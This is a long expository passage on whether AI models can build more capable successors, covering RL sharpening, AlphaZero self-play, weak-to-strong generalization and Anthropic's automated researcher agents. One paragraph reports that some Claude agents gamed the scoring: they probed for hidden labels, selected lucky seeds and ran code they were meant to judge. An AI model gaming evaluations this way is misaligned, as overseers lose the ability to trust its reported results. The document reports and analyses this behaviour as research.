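In experiments with 50 answers per question, sharpening improved the accuracy of the small model Phi-3.5-Mini by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic problems and 2% on school mathematics. These gains are relative to the accuracy of the model's usual answers, so a 19% gain would raise a score of 40 to about 48. They slightly overstate the improvement because they come from the best point in each training run. The successor is faster and more reliable than the builder because it gives in one attempt an answer that the builder needed 50 attempts and a selection step to find. Its training used only the builder's own probabilities as a signal.

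Those probabilities can also mislead. For Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model, they were sometimes so unreliable that considering more answers lowered its accuracy. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 tended to assign high probabilities to short answers, because a short text has fewer probabilities to multiply together. But the short answers left out the reasoning the model needed to solve the problem.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

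Many recent models have learned to reason by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores each attempt. This loop is not closed, because the score comes from outside the model, but the model still writes every attempt it learns from. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training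 problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' success, since a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Making the trained models' output more random did not eliminate the difference between them and the original models.

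The comparison depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose a builder solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and its successor solves it half the time. With one attempt each, the successor seems to have a new ability. But the builder's chance of success rises to 23% with 256 attempts and 98% with 4,000, so the same change then looks like a gain in reliability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would eventually contain the right solution. With unlimited attempts, no training can add an ability, for much the same reason that Yampolskiy's proof ruled out self-improvement.

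The number of attempts that is practical also depends on the task. A programmer with a good set of tests can let a model fail 999 times. Somebody asking for a diagnosis or a research plan usually can't, because they would have to judge every answer themselves. For them, a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use, so a successor that gives it half the time has, in practice, gained a new ability.

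The best-known case for the other side is ProRL, a 2025 experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises its argument as follows: given novel tasks and enough training time, a model can discover and reinforce genuinely new solutions. The survey concludes that both sides may be right in different circumstances. Training sharpens skills a model already has, but it may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's competence.

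Later experiments mostly support Yue and colleagues on mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model normally got wrong before training and normally got right after it. The original model solved every one within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.

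Some evidence also supports longer training. When *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* continued a run for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% under lenient marking. The paper interprets this as a modest improvement in reasoning, whereas most of the gain from short training came from better formatting. But the rise does not by itself establish a new ability, because greater reliability with existing abilities would also produce it.

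The clearest evidence of expansion comes from models that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Each model had 64 attempts, with up to five searches in each. The number solved rose from 77 out of 100 to 81 on these two-step questions, and from 82 to 86 on questions that needed two separate searches. It stayed at 84 on mathematics, which was not part of the training.

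Across both kinds of search question, the trained model gained only ten problems and lost two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the effect is probably real but modest. Training on correct worked examples of the same problems instead reduced the number of two-step questions solved to 73. This suggests that the model benefited from trying its own searches and seeing which ones worked.

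Zhai and colleagues also found that the training mainly favoured strategies that the original model already used some of the time. This is compatible with the claim of a new ability when the task is long. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right half the time finishes about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% per step, it finishes about one attempt in eight. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now do a task that would previously have taken it too many attempts to be practical.

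Problems that the model never solves are harder to deal with. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a problem with no correct attempt gives the training nothing to reinforce. If a model fails all eight of its attempts, every score is zero, and no attempt is a better example than the others. Ashby made the same objection to a test that only ever reports failure. The paper's remedy is a curriculum, which in general means leading up to hard problems through easier ones. Skills learned on the easier problems may produce a first success on a hard one, which the training can then reinforce.

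On this evidence, short training on mathematics mostly makes models more reliable, and new abilities are most likely to appear in tasks with many steps or after long training. Reinforcement learning often fails to add abilities, but these experiments do not establish a general limit, because none used a model with more than 32 billion parameters and the largest companies can train for far longer.

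### What an outside test changes

The 2026 paper by Zenil and colleagues turns the objection to closed loops into a more general argument about self-improvement. It holds that learning to match one's own output is not an "improvement operator", meaning a procedure that reliably makes a model better. The loop can generate plenty of candidates, but it also needs something besides generation to select the better ones. If the model scores its own candidates, a rising score may only mean that its outputs match its own judgments more closely.

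The paper concedes that when a loop has a trusted outside test, such as the rules of Go, a proof checker or a measured running time, the share of human-written material could fall to almost nothing without closing the loop. The argument doesn't require people to be involved either. A machine that ran its own experiments and learned from the results would be autonomous, but the results could still correct its mistakes.

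The argument is strongest where the test itself must improve. A chess program can use the same rules forever, but a system that investigates an unfamiliar physical process must also decide what to measure and which results to trust. If the system chooses its own tests, it may choose ones that its favoured theory is likely to pass. The same difficulty makes research judgement hard to train.

The formal result is narrower than the paper's conclusion. It proves that perfect imitation yields a copy, but in the loops that Song and Huang studied, the model trains on a selection of its answers rather than on its ordinary output. Those loops did improve the models for a round or two. The paper's subtitle claims that self-improvement and the Singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but that term covers any system, including a neural network, that builds and tests explicit hypotheses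 such as programs or equations. The paper describes the recent frontier systems Fable and Astra as already moving in this direction. It therefore argues against one way of building a successor, and laboratories that test their models' work against real-world results are using a different one.

### Saturation and self-reference

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) proposed a different explanation for why self-improvement loops stop producing gains. The paper notes that when a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answers, the gains usually level off after a few rounds, and that without outside feedback the revisions often make its reasoning worse. Even programs that rewrite their own code rely on external benchmarks to tell which changes helped.

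The researchers compare this to von Neumann's threshold, below which automata can build only simpler automata. They suggest that the threshold for a language model is introspection, the ability to simulate its own workings well enough to find and fix its faults. Their formal model is a program that holds a description of itself. It simulates that description for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and rewrites the description accordingly. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such self-referring programs can exist. The researchers conjecture that only a system with this structure can keep improving itself without human help, and they find no evidence that current language models have it in full.

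The construction shows that a program can examine and modify itself, which answers the worry that self-reference is paradoxical. But it assumes that the program already has a way to evaluate the result, which a closed loop lacks. A model that could simulate itself perfectly would predict that it will give the popular wrong answer to question B, but it would still need some way to find out that the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues accept part of this point, since they treat model collapse as a separate obstacle that would affect "even a theoretically perfect self-model".

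Their evidence of saturation also has a simpler explanation. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the loops stopped helping once the models' judgement was no better than their answers. More self-knowledge might help a model use its judgement more fully, but it could not reveal a mistake that the model's judgement and answers share.

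## AlphaZero and learning from an outside score

In October 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, starting from random moves. AlphaZero followed two months later, using a more general version of the method that also worked for chess and its Japanese relative, shogi. Each program produced all its own training games, much as a language model in a closed loop produces its own text, but the rules of the game determined who had won. In Go, for example, the winner is whoever controls more of the board at the end.

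### How the loop works

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop built around a single neural network. For any position, the network gives each move a probability, a first guess at what to play. It also estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its parameters start random, so both outputs are useless at first.

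Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. Each pass, called a simulation, starts from the current position and follows a sequence of moves and replies until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the estimate to the running average of every move that led there. At each step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest value of

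average estimate so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations already run on it, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The search tries a move with a high P early. As n grows, the second term shrinks, and the move gets more simulations only if its average is good.

Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to a capture and 5% to a quiet defensive move. The search shows that the capture loses a large group of stones six moves later, so the move's average value falls. The search runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, and 1,200 of them go to the defensive move. The extra computation has found a better move than the network's first guess.

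The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules give a result. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term compares the result, z, with the network's estimate, v, so it is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second compares the network's probability for each move, p, with the move's share of the simulations, π. In the example, training pushes the defensive move from 5% towards 75%. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better games to learn from.

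### Why the search needs a result

AlphaGo Zero plays far better with search than without it. Silver and Schrittwieser's team measured the difference on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time. The program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice. If the Elo formula held over so wide a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Even so, training had put much of what the search found into the network, which was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that had beaten the European champion using search on 176 graphics processors.

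Search helps even though it relies on the network's own estimates. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that averaging over many positions tends to cancel out the network's errors. Traditional chess programs instead follow the best line for each side, so one badly misjudged position can determine the move.

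Averaging cannot remove an error that affects all the positions in the same direction. If the network overrates a certain kind of attack, the search will tend to overrate it too. Game results can correct this, because a program that keeps losing with the attack learns to lower its estimates. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program "becomes its own teacher". It generates the games it learns from, but the rules of Go determine who wins them.

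Besides the rules, the designers supplied the scoring method, a network suited to a grid, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no important difference. They also chose the learning method, which AlphaGo Zero never altered.

### Training and match results

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, the second time with a larger network. It trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game.

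| Program and game | Training time | Training games | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
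| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | 140 million | AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | Won 61% |

AlphaZero's training times were short because it used a great deal of computing power, including 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate games. The match results come from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, which is the final version of the 2017 paper. Yamashita (2019) noticed, in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, that the final version reports much longer Go training than the first, which listed 34 hours and 21 million games.

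The evidence that AlphaGo Zero surpassed people is strong but indirect, because it relies on games that other versions of AlphaGo played against people. AlphaGo Lee had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, and AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. In chess, AlphaZero first beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, in a match of 100 games at a minute per move. Critics complained that these conditions had handicapped Stockfish. AlphaZero won again in a rerun where, according to the chess news site ChessBase, Stockfish had much better conditions. AlphaZero also won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

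DeepMind trained another network with AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate expert human moves. This network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human corner sequences, then came to play new variations more often. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

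### Which premise fails

According to the bootstrap argument, a builder must either supply an ability or recognise it. A network that plays Go at random can do neither, since it cannot distinguish a strong opening from a weak one. But scoring a finished game takes no skill at playing. The argument's conclusion is false for AlphaZero, and which premise fails depends on whether the scoring rules count as part of the builder. If they do, AlphaZero refutes premise 3, that a builder cannot recognise an ability above its own. If they don't, it refutes premise 1, because something other than the builder contributed.

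In a single round of AlphaZero's training, the new network mostly learns to do quickly what the previous one did with the help of search, so the gain is in speed or reliability. But the program uses the time saved to search again from better first guesses, and so finds still better moves.

AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when a newer one won more than 55% of 400 games against it. That margin is about 35 Elo points, which the older network could probably make up by searching for longer. A hundred such steps add up to 3,500 points. In theory, even the first random network could play perfectly by searching every possible game, but no computer could finish that search. The program therefore ended training with a new ability, even though each step may have made it only slightly faster or more reliable. It gained no research judgement, because people had chosen both the game and the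 way it learned.

### Where the ratings flatten, and Felten's argument

AlphaZero's progress in chess slowed well before training ended. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours, or 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. After the remaining 400,000 steps, it scored 64% against Stockfish in the first match, counting draws as half a point. As *truth from zero* (2017) points out, that is a lead of only about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero stayed less than 700 points above the best human chess players, compared with more than 1,500 in Go and shogi. Frequent draws between strong chess players partly explain the smaller gap in chess, because they compress the ratings.

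Progress in Go continued for longer but also slowed. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the best human player, Ke Jie, at about 3,700 points, AlphaGo Zero at over 4,000 after three days of training from random play, and a larger version at almost 5,200 after 40 days. The second run used a larger network and ran 37 days longer than the first, but finished less than 1,200 points higher.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, used chess to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion in a January 2018 post for CITP, the university's technology policy centre. For over 30 years, chess hardware and algorithms had improved exponentially, while the ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line. Felten suggested that designing machines might follow the same pattern, with exponential increases in a machine's intelligence bringing only linear increases in its design skill. If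 intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would increase roughly as T log T, where T is time. Between T = 10 and T = 100, it would rise 20-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line. Felten considered this plausible but not proven, and he put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

Readers objected that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on it could represent exponential progress. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted, as Chalmers had, that the curve's shape depends on the scale. He defended Elo as the natural measure because chess officials chose it long before the debate about AI and use evenly spaced ratings to divide players into classes. A reader replied that we can only rank players and that any numerical scale is arbitrary, and Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

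Felten also argued that chess ratings would soon level off on any scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. A player who makes a mistake in only one of every two games against a perfect opponent will at least draw the other, and so score at least 25% overall. That player is no more than about 200 Elo points below perfection. He cited research suggesting that perfect play would rate around 3,600, with AlphaZero perhaps at 3,500. A correspondence chess master disagreed, arguing that AlphaZero's new style showed that earlier programs had been further from perfection than people thought. The chess master suggested testing programs on endgames with seven or fewer pieces, where computers have already worked out the best moves.

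The best reply to Felten is to ask how long each improvement takes, which does not depend on any scale of intelligence. People designed the chess programs throughout those 30 years, so the straight line shows what their work and faster computers achieved. It does not show how progress would change if the programs helped design their successors. Chess also has a limit, perfect play, and there may be no comparable limit nearby in AI design. In a later post on Freedom to Tinker (2018), the centre's blog, Felten allowed that a better solution to one task may improve others, "multiplying the improvement".

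This reply weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that an explosion will happen. AlphaZero's improvements did feed back into its training, because stronger networks produced better games, yet its progress still slowed. How far this applies to AI research is uncertain, since AlphaZero could not change its own learning method.

### Proofs, programs and research directions

Mathematics can also supply an outside signal. In a system called Metamath, proofs are written so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI repeatedly trained its GPT-f model on the model's own checked proofs. GPT-f proved about 57% of the test theorems, compared with 21% for the previous best system, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Since these were different systems, the retraining accounts for only part of the gap.

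When the problems are too hard, checking proofs gives a less helpful signal than the result of a game. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains that the reward is usually just success or failure on a completed proof. AlphaZero always faced an opponent about as strong as itself, so it had both good and bad results to learn from at every stage. A theorem's difficulty is fixed, so some developers generate easier problems that lead up to it.

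DeepMind's AlphaProof applied this kind of training to a very large set of problems. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the method. The system automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into formal language, then learned by reinforcement learning to find proofs that Lean would accept (Nature Asia, 2025). Even a mistranslated statement can be useful practice, because Lean checks the proof against the formal statement.

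Together with a separate geometry system, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. It needed several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). For difficult problems, AlphaProof could also continue training on the problem it was trying to solve. The medal score alone doesn't show how much of its skill came from its own checked proofs, but the training shows that the method works well beyond board games. The successor solves problems more reliably than its predecessor, and perhaps solves some that its predecessor couldn't with any practical amount of computation.

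Tests for computer code are a less dependable signal than a proof checker, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2028. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass, but it will give the wrong answer for 2100. Training on the test results would reward it as much as a correct program. A test for 2100 would catch the mistake, but someone must think to include it.

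The choice of a research direction is even harder to score. AlphaZero played about 1,360 training games of chess per second. If testing one research direction took a month, a laboratory running 1,000 projects at once would need almost 3,700 years to get as many results as AlphaZero got from its chess training. A language model starts with far more knowledge than AlphaZero and should need far fewer examples. But the results of research projects would be harder to interpret than those of chess games, since a project can fail because the idea was bad or because someone carried it out badly.

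Some smaller research decisions do have a clear outcome. A model can predict which of two changes to a training program will produce fewer errors, and a short experiment can show whether the prediction was right. But it may take years to find out whether the research question was worth asking.

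## A weak teacher and a stronger student

Many tasks have no rule, proof checker or quick experiment that can score an answer, so developers have to train a model on the answers of a fallible teacher. The bootstrap argument implies that this student can at best equal its teacher. Researchers have tested this by training models on the work of weaker players or weaker models and comparing the students with their teachers.

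### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The players' ratings were capped at 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. The training text included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

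The first two models both reached a rating of about 1,500, and the third did not get past that level. The first model was about 500 points ahead of the best of its teachers, so by the Elo formula it should score about 95% against that player.

A model trained this way gives each move a probability close to the share of players who would choose it. If it picks moves at random in those proportions, it plays like a mixture of its teachers, and the researchers prove that such a mixture cannot beat the best of them. But lowering a setting called the temperature makes the model favour its most probable move. Near zero temperature, this works like the vote on question A, except that the votes come from thousands of people instead of one model's repeated attempts. The right move gets the most votes even if most players miss it, as long as they make different mistakes.

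Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. A few such positions can decide a game, because weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder.

As on question B, the method fails when the teachers share an error. If most players fall for a trap, the mistaken move becomes the model's most probable one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that something similar held back the third model, because a player rated 1,000 may play like a 1,500 player who makes random slips, but a 1,500 player does not play like a 2,000 player who does. They found less variety in the higher-rated group's moves, though they could measure it only in common positions such as openings.

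The students improved by becoming more reliable. The researchers say they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not. Still, when the students had one attempt per move, as people do in chess, their teachers' ability did not set an upper limit on theirs.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing got over 80% right. The paper also describes two ways a model can surpass a group of teachers that don't rely on a vote. If lawyers write mostly about law and cryptographers mostly about cryptography, a model can learn each subject from the people who know it, even if everyone else shares the same misconceptions. A model can also combine facts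 from different writers, which comes closer to a new ability. If one writer knows which town a composer was born in and another knows which country the town is in, a model that learns from both can name the country, though neither writer could.

All of these routes depend on differences between the teachers, though a vote can also remove a single teacher's random errors. A builder that writes all of its successor's training text is a single teacher. The successor can become more reliable than the builder by dropping its random errors, as in sharpening, but it will learn any mistake the builder makes consistently.

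### Small models as teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used a single small model as the teacher in place of people. They first fine-tuned it on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples, which it often got wrong. They fine-tuned the student, a much larger pretrained model, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct answers and called its performance the "strong ceiling".

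Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as

PGR = (student − teacher) / (strong ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct answers 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the model trained on correct answers has a PGR of 1.

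All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different margins.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as science questions and judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
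| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The poor result on chatbot replies matters most for the researchers' purpose, since developers use such predictions to train assistants.

A student with unlimited examples would learn to copy its teacher exactly, mistakes included, and its PGR would be zero. In practice, students of much weaker teachers often improved early in training and then got worse as they picked up the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

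Burns and colleagues had more success with a training objective that also rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they differed from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Favoring the student's predictions over the teacher's can help only if the student already has some knowledge or ability that the teacher lacks.

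### What the student already knew

The researchers had expected this. They wrote that the teacher doesn't need to teach new capabilities, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Two of their other results support this. On many tasks, showing the largest models five worked examples, with no further training, did about as well as fine-tuning them on correct answers. On chess puzzles, some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same pretrained model with no teacher.

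PGR can overstate how much the student learned from the teacher, because it measures progress from the teacher's score instead of the student's own starting score. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters scored 52.6% on general-knowledge questions. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 79.4% before the teacher had taught it anything. Training on the teacher's labels raised this to 86.0%, and training on correct answers raised it to 87.0%. By the formula above, the student already had a PGR of 0.78 before this training, and the teacher's labels raised it to 0.97. Most of the student's lead over the teacher therefore came from pretraining.

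Later work found that weak-to-strong generalization in language models depends heavily on pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used copies of two models saved at different points during pretraining, 154 from one model and 317 from the other. They trained each copy to judge whether chatbot replies were helpful or harmless, using a weak model's labels. Roughly the first 15 copies of one model failed to beat their teacher. Later copies did beat it, and then their scores levelled off.

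The weak labels trained only a final layer that turned the network's internal activity into a verdict. The rest of the network stayed fixed, so whatever the student understood about helpful or harmless replies must have come from pretraining. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between a small and a large model, because the network's design and the teacher both stayed the same. But the experiment covered only one kind of task, and the results might differ for mathematics or programming.

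Theoretical work shows that a student can beat its teacher through advantages other than pretraining, such as a larger network, a stronger preference for simple solutions, or too little training to absorb the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with none of these advantages, which differs from its teacher only in that it sees too few of the teacher's examples to copy it exactly. In another simplified model, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that the student's error can shrink to roughly the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with 10% error could produce a student with about 1%, ignoring constants. The gain is smaller or disappears for other targets and lengths of training.

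A gain also requires the two models to disagree, because a student that always gives its teacher's answer gets the same score. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's lead is at least as large as the disagreement between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 pairs of language models and found that students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers. It measured similarity by how often two models give the same answers, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. This correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

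Better selection of labels has closed much of the gap that OpenAI left open. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to read a teacher's internal activity and estimate whether its answer was correct, then kept only the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. A 13-billion-parameter student that started at 73.8% reached 74.7% when trained on unfiltered labels, 80.9% on filtered labels and 81.2% on correct answers. The network learned from questions with known answers in a different test, so the method does use an outside signal from a related task. It worked less well on a different kind of task, for instance when the researchers moved from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

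### Nine Claude agents and two researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an attempt to automate research on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave it to nine agents, which were copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that could run programs and act on the results over many steps. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had done worst.

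Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared findings and code with each other. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five more days and 800 cumulative hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

One method, with a PGR of 0.93, relied heavily on the student's own consistency. It had the student compare two replies in both orders. A sound preference should not depend on the order, so the method adjusted the student until its preferences were confident and the same in both orders. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, used the student's own predictions to estimate which of the teacher's labels were probably wrong, corrected those labels, and retrained the student on them. Both methods drew on knowledge the student already had.

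The comparison with people favors the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time, and they were adapting known methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and with so many tries, some methods will score well partly by luck. The researchers concede that their test set was "essentially" a validation set, meaning one used to guide the work instead of to judge the finished result.

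Some agents also cheated. One trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting settings, kept the best scorer, and used it to train the next. Agents worked out some correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a programming task, they ran the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

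A better test is whether the methods work on tasks that the agents had not used to develop them. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, gives these scores for two methods. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, the latter twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. The researchers could adjust settings for the new tasks but could not change the methods, so these results show that at least one method works beyond a single dataset.

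A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method it tried there as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 was apparently never tried at that scale. Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because they used too crude a way of asking the model for its preferences. One failed trial doesn't show whether the ideas work on large models, but it is a reason not to treat 0.97 as a general result.

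People chose a problem with a single numerical score, selected the two models, built the datasets, wrote the baseline methods and kept the correct labels on a separate server. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human baseline. But the agents did worse when people prescribed the steps of their work. So people helped most by deciding what to explore and how to measure success, which is a large part of research judgement.

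Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could partly make up for a lack of such judgement. That seems right for this problem, where a server could score every idea, but it does not apply to problems where nobody can tell which experiment succeeded.

The study also does not show a model building one better than itself, because Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than the 4-billion-parameter student it worked on. The student became more reliable at judging replies, and the signal that guided the agents came from correct labels that people had collected.

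### What a chain of successors would need

These experiments show that a student can outperform its teacher. But the student is still limited by its strong ceiling, the best it could do if it learned from correct answers. Suppose a teacher scores 60 on some open-ended scale, the student's strong ceiling is 80, and each round of teaching closes half the gap between the teacher's score and the student's ceiling. The first student scores 70. If it then teaches a fresh copy of the same pretrained model, that copy scores 75, the next scores 77.5, and no copy ever passes 80. Scores can keep rising past 80 only if something other than the teaching raises the ceiling, such as better pretraining. If successive students are better pretrained and have ceilings of 80, 100 and 120, they score 70, 85 and 102.5.

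Burns and colleagues built a short chain of the second kind for chess puzzles, with two models of intermediate size between the teacher and the final student. Several small steps worked better than one large one. The same approach brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who used filtered labels, also report growing gains when each student became the next teacher.

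In OpenAI's chain, each model labelled examples for the next, but the extra ability came from other sources: larger networks, more compute, pretraining text written by people, and human choices of network and training method. The chess games in the pretraining text, for instance, all involved players rated 1,800 or higher. A model could still help make its successor more capable, for example by making pretraining more efficient, but that is different work from labelling examples, and these experiments did not test it.

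It is less clear whether the ceiling depends on human examples. OpenAI's researchers worried that their students had already seen human-level answers to similar questions during pretraining, which might make those abilities easier to draw out than abilities beyond any person's. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to teach models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The students did much better than AlexNet, so a weak teacher can draw out an ability that the student never saw anyone demonstrate. But people still recognise objects well, and the researchers had correct labels to measure the improvement against, whereas nobody could calculate the PGR for an ability that no person or model yet has.

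In a long chain, teachers and students could also end up with too little disagreement to learn from. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. If successive generations learn from much the same text, and partly from each other's answers, a teacher will have less to teach its student, and the two will be more likely to share errors that neither can detect.

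## AI agents that improve the training of other models

Besides labelling examples for a successor, a model can speed up the successor's training code or run the training. AI companies and academic researchers have been measuring how well models do this work since at least 2024. They measure running times and test scores, which are outside signals, so nobody has to rely on the builder's own claim that something improved.

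### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by trial and error. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, code that runs and scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and shows them, with their scores, to Gemini, Google's family of language models. Gemini proposes changes, and the evaluator scores the new version. AlphaEvolve keeps promising versions in the database, including some that score lower but take an unusual approach, and builds on them in later rounds.

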